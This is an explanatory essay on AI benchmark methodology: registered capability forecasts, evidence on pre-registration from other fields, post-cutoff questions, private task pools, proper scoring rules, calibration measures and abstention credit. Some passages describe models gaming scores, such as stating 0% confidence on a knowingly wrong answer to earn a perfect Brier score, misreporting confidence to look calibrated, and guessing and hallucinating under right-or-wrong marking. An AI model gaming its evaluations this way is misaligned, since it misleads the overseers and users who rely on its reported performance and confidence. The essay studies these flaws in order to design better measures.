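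OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then took the logarithm of a model's pass rate on each problem, reversed the sign and averaged the results over the problems. OpenAI found that this average is roughly α × C^(−k), where C is the computing power used in training and α and k are positive constants. If a tenfold increase in computing power lowers the average from 2 to 1, a typical pass rate rises from 14% to 37%. Another tenfold increase should halve the average again, to 0.5, and raise the typical pass rate to 61%.

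OpenAI published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that the other groups came out almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Readers have to take some of this on trust, because OpenAI doesn't say where it registered the predictions. The omission of the hardest problems also matters, because the method only works if every model in the fit solves each problem at least occasionally. It therefore can't predict an ability that the small models lack altogether, which may be the most important kind for decisions about safety.

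OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped that others would do the same. Some of the clearest recent examples come from Marin, an open project that trains language models and publishes its methods. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the information page for one Marin model, reports a registered forecast for the largest model in the same series. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, and needed 300 times less computing power than the training run. In May 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reported that a model with 129 billion parameters had reached a lower loss than the registered forecast of 2.252. A better result than forecast is still a forecasting error, so a registration should include a range as well as a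 single figure.

Loss is easier to predict than a benchmark score. Marin's small models stay near chance on some benchmarks even as the probability they assign to the right answer rises steadily. The team therefore predicts that probability, then converts it into a score using a curve fitted to other developers' models. Researchers disagree about how widely such methods apply. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of formulas can cover every task, because performance on some tasks levels off or worsens as models grow. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues report in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple power law describes benchmark accuracy, provided the amount of training text stays in proportion to model size.

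Outsiders can register predictions too. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to predict how models would perform on harder tasks, such as agentic ones. Three underlying abilities accounted for about 97% of the variation in the standard benchmark scores they analysed. The researchers registered their fitted formulas and promised to report how well these predicted the performance of future models.

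A registered prediction gives readers something to compare the final score with. A score far above it would be a reason to look for leaked test questions, and one far below it might point to a fault in training or testing. But a developer can train towards the benchmark until the score matches the prediction, so a match doesn't prove that the score reflects true performance.

A prediction is also worth little if the answer was already public. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked Claude to guess the accuracy of AI systems from their names, a few public facts and some sample questions. On seven benchmarks from before the model's training cutoff, the guesses explained 50% to 89% of the differences between systems. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, Claude guessed without sample questions, and ranking the systems by its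 guesses was little better than ranking them by release date. The missing sample questions may explain some of the drop, but Claude had probably also learned a good deal about the older benchmarks in training.

### Questions newer than the model

Evaluators of an existing model can wait for new questions instead. A model whose training ended in August 2025 can't have memorised the questions from a contest first held in February 2026. The argument is strongest for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can keep a copy of the original file and check that it hasn't changed.

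*Seirênes* (2026) uses this approach to test a new training method on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, released in September 2024 and August 2025. The older model's score on AIME 2026 rose from 5.3 to 17.8, and the newer one's score on the 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament rose from 31.9 to 39.4. Neither original model could have seen these problems, but the researchers trained both further, so readers also need to know the dates of the extra training data.

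Competitions are convenient because their dates are public, but many are now too easy for models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes how MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, retired its 2025 and 2026 contests because scores were nearing the maximum and the problems might have leaked. MathArena now writes new questions each month from recent research papers and retires them after three months. Of the 57 final-answer questions in the August 2026 edition, 25 came from papers that had just settled an open problem, so their answers had not been in print before those papers. The models can use mathematical software but not the internet, where they could look up the papers.

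One such edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of a reviewer's time, though MathArena skipped July for lack of money. New tests also tend to be short, which makes their scores noisy. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5% in August and 90.4% in October, but each edition had around 50 questions, so the gap could easily be chance.

*ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to thirteen science olympiads and records when each set of problems became public. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, scored 25.2 out of 30 on the 2025 physics olympiad and 28 on the one held in July 2026. If it had memorised the older problems, one would expect a higher score on the 2025 exam. However, the two exams may differ in difficulty, and the 2026 answers went through a stricter marking procedure.

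Dates need checking as carefully as scores. Zhao and colleagues compare five models with human medallists and state that all five came out before the competitions began. However, OpenAI released one of the five, GPT-5, in August 2025, after the 2025 physics and chemistry olympiads, which Zhao and colleagues themselves date to July.

So far, there is little sign that leaked questions have greatly inflated mathematics scores overall. Dekoninck and colleagues found that models nearly always do about as well on editions from before the model's release as on later ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* looked for unexpectedly high scores on AIME 2025 and found a small excess that could be chance (p = 0.15). These results are averages over many models, so they can't rule out leakage in a particular one. The coding benchmarks described earlier show how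 serious leakage can be.

New questions don't prevent selective reporting. An evaluator can still try 20 prompts on the day a contest becomes public and publish only the best score. To prevent this, the evaluator can register the model, prompt and marking rules before the contest takes place. AIME is held every February, so a team could file its plan in January, when nobody outside the competition has seen the problems. There are only 30 problems a year, and if a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The team would probably need to register several contests together to get a more precise estimate.

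## What pre-registration has achieved and where it fails

Medicine, psychology and economics have used registration for long enough that researchers can compare studies with and without it. One of the widest gaps is in heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large drug and dietary supplement trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did.

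The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, but all of the later ones had, and registering required them to declare a main outcome. Without that requirement, researchers could measure a dozen outcomes and lead with whichever improved. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterward, about half of the later trials might have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier rate.

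Kaplan and Irvin point out that around 2000 ordinary heart care had also improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. They could largely rule out the possibility that later trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos barely changed. But registration and publication date coincide exactly in their sample, so the data can't separate their effects, and they make no causal claim. The start years they list raise a further doubt, because 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened and can only have registered partway through.

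*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* compares registered and unregistered trials in a sample of 486. Favourable results appeared in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). The timing of registration seemed to matter less. The rate was 64% for trials that registered before collecting their main outcome and 76% for the rest, but the study did not find this difference significant.

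### Registered Reports and ordinary registration

Psychologists often use a stricter form of registration, the Registered Report. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. If it accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it.

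Scheel and colleagues compared the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44% of the Registered Reports had a positive result, compared with 96% of the ordinary papers. It describes the ordinary papers as a random sample of papers containing the phrase "test the hypothesis", but *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes them as coming from the same journals and period as the Registered Reports, which would make them a closer match.

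A Registered Report removes two biases. Researchers can't adjust the analysis until they get a positive result, and the journal can't reject the paper for a negative one. In principle, the journals' choices alone could explain the gap in positive results. Suppose 44 of every 100 studies find a positive result without any such adjustment. If journals publish all 44 and only two of the other 56, then 96% of published papers will be positive. That would be an extreme filter, however. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites an estimate that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones. At those rates, only 62% of published papers would be positive.

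Studies registered without the journal's promise show no such gap. Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 registered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the registered studies and 68% in the unregistered ones. The registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and more of them included a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Vaccaro cites van den Akker's study as evidence that registered studies report more null results, but it did not find that.

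Van den Akker and colleagues may have missed a difference between the registered studies and the others because they counted results differently in the two groups. They counted tests of planned hypotheses in the registered studies but nearly every result in the others, including minor ones that may be less likely to come out positive.

In economics, the amount of detail in the plan may matter. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examines 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials. It compares the number of results just above the usual threshold for statistical significance with the number just below. An excess just above the threshold suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses or that journals preferred significant results.

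Registration alone made no difference to this pattern. Of the 83 registered articles, 44 had a detailed analysis plan, and their borderline results were about 10 percentage points less likely to be statistically significant than those of the other 39. But the articles with a plan did not differ significantly from unregistered ones, so the difference may reflect something about the registered articles without a plan as much as the benefits of having one. Brodeur and colleagues had not registered this comparison, and they call it exploratory.

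None of these studies assigned registration at random, and researchers who register may already be more careful or may choose different questions. Changes in registration rules give somewhat better evidence because individual researchers don't choose when they happen. Brodeur and colleagues mention two studies of such changes in medicine. Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced the bias from drug-company sponsorship, while Fang and Humphreys found no change in results near the significance threshold after medical journals began to require registration.

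The share of positive results is an indirect measure of how many false findings researchers report, because it can also fall when they test less promising ideas.

### Six students and two workshops

There is much less evidence from machine learning. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their pre-registration template in 90-minute video sessions. The students had to predict depression in American teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 predictors. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to a choice before training a model. One student wanted to register two versions of the problem, one predicting a category and the other a number. Another later preferred a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the plan.

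Hofman and colleagues then asked what the students would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would stick to the plan. The other three, who had recently heard why the template exists, described adjusting the model and going back to the test data, which would make the final score too high unless they reported every attempt. Five of the six still saw benefits in registering.

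The interviews suggest that the problem is common and that a registration form alone won't fix it. They can't show how much registration changes published scores, because there was no comparison group and the sessions ended before anyone had a result to publish. In her blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the study, calls the procedure "still an honor system".

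NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted pre-registration workshops in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers accepted papers before the researchers ran their experiments, so the workshops used the Registered Reports format. Hofman and colleagues consider this format harder to organise than ordinary pre-registration because someone has to find qualified reviewers for every plan. They mention the workshops as a precedent but give no results from them.

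There is almost no direct evidence on how pre-registration affects AI benchmarks. Nobody seems to have compared scores from registered and unregistered evaluations, or checked which hold up better on new questions. The next-model experiments by Thomas and colleagues come closest, but they concern language models as measuring instruments. The case for registering benchmarks therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic of selection and on mixed results from other fields.

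### How registration goes wrong

A vague pre-registration hardly restricts a researcher. Brodeur and colleagues found registrations that listed outcomes such as "female empowerment" or "business practices", which are broad enough to define after seeing the data. An AI evaluator who registers a test of "reasoning" without naming the questions or the metric has the same freedom. Brodeur and colleagues found no clear sign that specific descriptions reduced p-hacking, although a modest effect would be hard to detect in 83 articles.

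Even a precise plan does little if researchers depart from it without saying so. About a third of the results in those 83 articles concerned outcomes the registration had not described, and eight articles reported no registered outcome at all. Economists have no firm custom of disclosing such departures. Brodeur and colleagues also cite Franco and colleagues, who studied a programme of registered survey experiments and found that about 40% of the published studies left out some experimental conditions and about 70% left out some outcomes in the questionnaire. Readers can discover undisclosed departures only by comparing the paper with the plan, which few have time to do.

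Some researchers file their plans too late. They registered many of the older heart trials in ClinicalTrials.gov only after publishing the results. Brodeur and colleagues counted an economics trial as pre-registered if it was registered before it ended, and only 29 of the 83 were registered before they began. Brodeur and colleagues also wrote their own plan late, after collecting the test results but before recording which articles were registered. They call the whole study exploratory because they can't prove that they hadn't already analysed the data.

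There seems to be no documented case in AI evaluation of a researcher filing many registrations and reporting only the one that succeeds. The nearest example is Meta's testing of 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, which involved no registrations. The practice could be hard to spot because, as Hofman and colleagues note, the registries OSF and AsPredicted let researchers keep a plan private until they choose to release it, so the plans for failed studies can stay hidden.

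Finally, a team can follow its plan faithfully and still learn little because the test is invalid. Hofman and colleagues give as examples a metric that poorly reflects success in real use and a dataset that doesn't represent the cases of interest. In AI, a team that had registered an evaluation on SWE-bench Verified and followed its plan exactly would still have graded its model with the faulty tests that OpenAI later found. The registration might even have done some harm if readers had taken it as a sign of quality.

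### Experiments that cost a dollar

Some researchers see little point in pre-registering experiments that are cheap and quick to run. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who used language models as simulated people in economic experiments. They argue that pre-registration works for traditional experiments because high costs already discourage researchers from running them repeatedly. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be."

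Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap. Anyone can try 20 prompts in a morning and keep the best result, whereas a psychologist can't afford to do the same with 20 groups of volunteers. Vaccaro compares this with meta-analysis, in which researchers pool published studies. Pooling them costs almost nothing, yet registries for meta-analyses have wide support because researchers have so much freedom in choosing which studies to include. Other fields have therefore seen the same danger, though wide support isn't evidence that the registries work.

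Sceptics can afford to repeat cheap experiments. But if the original score was lucky, rerunning the published code with the same prompt and questions will mostly reproduce it. A sceptic needs to try fresh questions or other reasonable prompts, and Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will often do this.

The objection is stronger against the time stamp, which can't rule out secret trial runs. The pilot history that Vaccaro asks for also depends on researchers being honest. When experiments are easy to run, registration mainly helps honest researchers avoid fooling themselves. A suspicious reader will still want a test on a new model or new questions.

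### Plans that developers can read

A detailed public plan is hard for the evaluator to evade, but developers can use the same detail to train their models for the test. Volunteers in a psychology experiment seldom read the registry beforehand, whereas a company whose sales depend on a benchmark has good reason to.

One answer is for the evaluator to seal the plan by publishing only a fingerprint of the plan's file, such as the SHA-256 hash described earlier, and releasing the text after the test. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise a developer could compute the fingerprints of likely plans and look for a match. A registry could stop evaluators from hiding failures by showing how many sealed plans each evaluator has filed and opening them all on a fixed date.

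Sealing protects the questions only until the evaluator uses them. To test a commercial model online, the evaluator has to send every question to the company, which may keep a copy. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) contrasts this with the SAT, the American college admission test. Students remember only a little of what they saw, but a stored question can end up in the next model's training data. Evaluators therefore have to keep replacing their private questions.

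Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish what a test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so, but keep the questions and answers private. The SAT works roughly this way, and NIST's face recognition test keeps its images secret while publishing its protocols and detailed results. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards also use private questions, but the company supplies training data to AI developers, so readers have to take more on trust. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly everything, so outsiders can check its results, but developers can also train on its questions.

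It is less clear whether the scoring rules should be public. Truong and colleagues call for public scoring methods, but they also criticise Chatbot Arena's public rating formula because companies can optimise for it. An evaluator can keep a formula private by sealing it, which still prevents changes after the results are in.

Private questions stop developers from memorising answers, but not from specialising in the kinds of task a test contains. *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), a second paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this problem as a game. Many tasks matter to society, and the evaluator knows only some of them. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer builds a model to maximise its expected score, and the evaluator then runs the test. If the evaluator announces a fixed list, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If it draws tasks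 at random from a private pool, the developer has to prepare for every task that might be in the pool, and these may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

But each round of testing shows the developer some of the tasks in the pool. If the evaluator draws k tasks per round, the variance of the score is about σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores across tasks. After t rounds, the developer has seen kt tasks. If N tasks matter in total, the upper limit on the harm from specialisation grows in proportion to kt/(kt + N).

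Suppose N is 400 and σ is 20 percentage points. With 10 tasks per round, the standard error is about 6 points, and the limit on harm reaches 20% of its maximum after ten rounds. With 40 tasks per round, the standard error falls to about 3 points, but the limit reaches 50% of its maximum after ten rounds.

New questions of the same kinds don't solve this problem, because the developer learns the mix of tasks. Knowing the mix does harm only if the mix is wrong, for example because too many tasks are in English. Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator can restore the incentive by finding out what the test neglects, perhaps from users' reports of failures, and correcting the mix. The faster the evaluator corrects it, the more tasks it can reveal per round.

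If the evaluator replaces a share ρ of the mix each round, they suggest choosing the k that minimises σ²/k + k/(ρN + k), which is

k* = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ).

With the same N and σ (written as 0.2) and a ρ of 0.1, this comes to about 1.3 tasks per round. That is more reasonable than it sounds, because a task in this model can be a whole benchmark. But the formula gives a unit of variance the same weight as a unit of potential harm, so a buyer who needs a stable ranking would probably want more tasks.

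The evidence for all this comes from theorems and a simulation built from MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam-style questions. No real developers took part, and the benefit of random draws depends on developers believing the pool is broad. Correction may also be slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

Still, the game suggests dividing a registration into a public part and a sealed part. The evaluator can publish the model version, the number of tasks, the rule for drawing them and the result that would count as success, while keeping the task pool and prompts sealed. Outsiders can't check a sealed pool for faults such as the lenient tests in SWE-Bench Pro, which auditors found by reading them. If the evaluator releases each round's tasks after using them, outsiders can check those tasks. The formulas above already account for this exposure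 because they assume that developers see every task drawn.

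## How a proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence

Pre-registration limits what an evaluator can do with a model's results, but it doesn't affect the model's stated confidence. On a test that counts only right answers, labelling every answer "99% certain" doesn't lower a model's score. To penalize false confidence, the evaluator has to score the stated confidence too.

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a score. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau described forecasters who were tempted to work out which forecast would score best instead of predicting the weather. He called this "playing the system" and looked for a score that would give them no reason to do it.

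*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition of a proper scoring rule, which also appears in the 2007 journal version. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p. The rule is proper if no other reported probability has a better expected score than p, and strictly proper if every other one has a worse expected score.

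### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In AI evaluation, the event is usually that the model's answer is correct. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which makes it twice as large. Both versions are still in use, so scores from two papers are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

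The proof that the rule is strictly proper takes a few lines. Suppose a model believes its answer is right with probability p and states q. It loses (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the expected loss is smallest when the model states its belief.

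With a belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 50% adds 0.2² to that loss, for a total of 0.25, and reporting 100% adds 0.3², for a total of 0.30. A small misstatement, such as 75% instead of 70%, adds only 0.0025, so the rule is much better at discouraging gross exaggeration than at enforcing precision.

The proof assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score and that nothing the forecaster does can change p. Under those conditions, reporting the true belief gives the best expected score, and under a strictly proper rule no other report does as well. This holds even when the belief is inaccurate, so a model that is 90% sure of a false answer still maximizes its expected score under that belief by reporting 90%.

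The guarantee also holds only on average, so a model that exaggerates its confidence can still score better by luck. Suppose two models each face ten questions with a 70% chance of being right, and one reports 70% confidence every time while the other reports 100%. The second gets the better Brier score whenever it makes at most one mistake, which happens about 15% of the time. Over 100 questions, it almost never gets the better score.

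Language models can break the second assumption because they choose the answer as well as the confidence. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect Brier score. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Brier score has this flaw when used alone as a training reward.

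It makes sense to give a probability that an answer is right, even though it is already either right or wrong, because a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about it, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) argues. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage, following Bruno de Finetti, used scoring rules to define subjective probability itself. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) explains that every proper rule leads a given forecaster to report the same number, so one can define that person's subjective probability as that number. An evaluator could apply this definition to a model without settling what goes on inside it, but only if the model adjusts its reports to improve its score. A model that merely repeats confident phrases from its training data may not do this.

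### The logarithmic score

The other common rule, which dates at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As a loss, it is −ln q if the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. The expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q < p and positive when q > p, so the expected loss is again lowest at q = p.

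The table compares the two rules for a model that believes its answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Brier loss if wrong | Expected Brier loss | Logarithmic loss if wrong | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.21 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.25 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.29 | 4.61 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.30 | infinite | infinite |

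If a model is 70% confident in an answer, reporting 50% or 90% raises its expected Brier loss by the same amount, since both are 20 points off. Its expected logarithmic loss rises more if it reports 90%. The two rules differ most near certainty. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 99% to 99.99% doubles the logarithmic loss to 9.2 but adds only 0.02 to the Brier loss. A single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the model's average logarithmic loss infinite, so evaluators who use this rule generally need to cap the stated confidence.

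A result by the statistician Mark Schervish, restated by Gneiting and Raftery, can help an evaluator choose between the rules. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if the stated confidence is above some threshold, which is higher when mistakes do more harm. A proper rule for yes-or-no events in effect adds up the losses of many such users with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 99% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The logarithmic score therefore suits a user who will rely on the model only when it is nearly certain.

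The two rules also differ on questions with several options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. The logarithmic loss is the same whether the model puts the other 60% on one wrong option or spreads it evenly over three. Brier's original score penalises the concentrated error more, giving 0.72 in the first case and 0.48 in the second. Statisticians disagree about which is better. José Bernardo argued that only the probability given to the truth should count, while atmospheric scientists have preferred rules that give credit for near misses.

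Infinitely many other rules are strictly proper, and a theorem associated with Savage shows how to construct them. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster's expected loss is p(1 − p), which forms an arch when plotted against the belief p. The expected loss from stating the same number every time, say 70%, is a straight line that touches the arch at p = 0.7 and lies above it everywhere else. Any other strictly concave curve produces a strictly proper rule in the same way, with one touching line giving the expected loss for each possible report. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some irregular cases, every strictly proper rule has this form.

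### Why a good score needs knowledge

Honesty keeps a model from losing points unnecessarily, but a low Brier score also depends on what the model knows. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives the formulas, which group the answers by stated confidence. Let group k contain n_k of the N answers, with stated confidence q_k and a share f_k that are right, and let f be the share right overall. The calibration error is the average of (q_k − f_k)², weighted by group size. The resolution is the average of (f_k − f)², weighted the same way, and the uncertainty is f(1 − f).

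The split follows from the algebra in the proof above. Within group k, the average loss is (q_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k). The first term, averaged over all groups, is the calibration error. The second term averages to the uncertainty, f(1 − f), minus the resolution, which is the variance of the f_k.

Suppose four models answer the same 200 questions. Each gets 95 of the 100 easy questions and 25 of the 100 hard ones right, for a total of 120. The models differ only in the confidence they state.

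| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 95% on easy questions, 25% on hard ones | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.24 | 0.1175 |
| 100% on easy questions, 50% on hard ones | 0.0325 | 0.1225 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Always 100% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

If the model that always gives 60% can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones, then 60% is its honest confidence and 0.24 is its best expected score. To improve, it would have to learn which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The model that gives 100% and 50% is overconfident on both kinds of question, but it scores better than the calibrated model because it can distinguish them. A Brier score alone therefore doesn't show how honest a model's confidence is.

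*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) suggests a minimum standard, counting a forecast as useful only if its score is below the uncertainty term, which is the score for always stating the overall rate. The model that always says 100% fails this test badly.

Calibration is usually easier to repair than resolution. Siegert shows that the calibration error equals the amount the score would fall if each stated confidence were replaced with the share of answers given at that confidence that were right. Doing this to the model that says 100% and 50% would lower its score from 0.15 to 0.1175. Brier describes a series of 85 real rain forecasts that needed this correction, since it rained on only half the occasions when the stated chance was 80% or more. The correction cannot help a model that always says 60% distinguish good answers from bad ones.

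Resolution measures only how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even if the wrong answers get the higher confidence. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is certain of the wrong outcome every time. Its resolution and calibration error are both as high as possible, and reversing its forecasts would make them perfect.

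Bröcker proves that every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts, though the formulas for the parts differ between scores. All weather forecasters in a city face the same weather, so their scores have the same uncertainty term. When a language model rates its own answers, however, the uncertainty term depends on the model's accuracy, so comparing models' scores takes care. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475 with no resolution. Evaluators who publish a Brier score should therefore publish the accuracy and the three parts with it.

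Dividing by the uncertainty term puts models on a common scale, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Murphy showed, though, that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### Alternatives that a model can game

Scoring a model only on accuracy gives it no reason to report its confidence honestly. If it answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question, it gets the same score whether it was 51% or 99% sure. In Gneiting and Raftery's terms, accuracy is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one, because honest reporting earns the best expected score, but so does any exaggeration that leaves the answer unchanged.

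Absolute error, |q − y|, rewards exaggeration, even though it seems like a natural measure of how far off a forecast was. The expected loss, p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, is a straight line in q, so the best report is always 0% or 100% unless p is exactly 50%. If a model's belief is 70%, its expected loss is 0.42 when it reports 70% and 0.30 when it reports 100%. If its belief is 30%, the best report is 0%.

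The most widely used measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between that confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. It has a different weakness, which the table of four models shows. The model that always says 60% and the one that says 95% for some answers and 25% for others both have an ECE of zero, although the second model's confidence is far more useful to someone deciding which answers to check.

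The always-60% model may lack information, but ECE can also reward a model for withholding information it has. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider forecasts whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster states a different number each time, so each group contains a single forecast. Since each outcome is either 0 or 1, the gap between forecast and outcome is at least a third. On 1,000 forecasts, the honest forecaster's ECE would be about 0.48, while someone who always said 50% would score about 0.013.

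Evaluators usually reduce this problem by sorting the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width. In this example, binning lowers the honest forecaster's ECE to about 0.025, still roughly twice that of the forecaster who always says 50%. The number of bins can also change which model looks better. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of an image classifier and found that the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality reversed when the number of bins changed from 2,000 to five. An evaluator who plans to report ECE should pre-register the number of bins.

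### Calibration measures that reward truthful reports

It is possible to measure calibration without rewarding misreports. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) began the systematic study of this problem for forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Its main example repeats a cycle of three events: a fair coin toss, an event that never happens and an event that always happens. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%, but ends up with some calibration error because the coin usually won't land heads exactly half the time.

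A strategic forecaster can remove that error. After heads, it assigns 50% to the event it knows won't happen, and after tails, to the event it knows will. Exactly half of its 50% forecasts then come true, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Haghtalab and colleagues make this trick less effective by computing the error on a random subset of the forecasts, because the forecaster can't tell which past errors will count. Under their measure, honest forecasting scores within a constant factor of the best possible result.

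Most AI benchmarks are simpler because the model gets no feedback on its earlier answers. For this setting, Hartline and colleagues designed a measure that makes honesty exactly optimal. For each boundary between 0% and 100%, it splits the forecasts into those below and those above. In each group, it sums the differences between stated probability and outcome and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the result over all boundaries.

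This works for much the same reason as the Brier score. The expected score consists of a penalty for departing from the true probabilities and a term for chance that no report can change. Lu and colleagues extend the approach to questions with more than two possible outcomes. When the evaluator scores only the model's confidence in its top answer, Lu and colleagues add a small penalty for wrong answers. Without it, a model could improve its score by changing which answer it ranks first.

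Even a truthful calibration measure shows little about how much a model knows. On a large enough test, the model that always assigns 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time will score close to zero, as any calibrated model should. Evaluators therefore need the Brier or logarithmic score to see whether a model's confidence is higher on its correct answers than on its wrong ones.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when forecasters see earlier outcomes, no measure can make honesty exactly optimal while also reliably separating calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones. This is because after a rare run of bad luck, such as a fair coin landing tails every time, a forecaster can repair its record by misreporting. The paper also constructs measures under which the possible gain from misreporting shrinks almost exponentially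 as the number of forecasts grows, becoming negligible over a long series.

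## Giving credit for "I don't know" in benchmarks

A scoring rule like the Brier score only works if the model states a probability, and most benchmarks don't collect one. They score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

Under this marking, the best policy is always to guess. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a 1% chance is worth taking. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the possible answers. They argue that right-or-wrong marking is one reason models still hallucinate, meaning they confidently state plausible falsehoods. When they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each made up a different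 answer.

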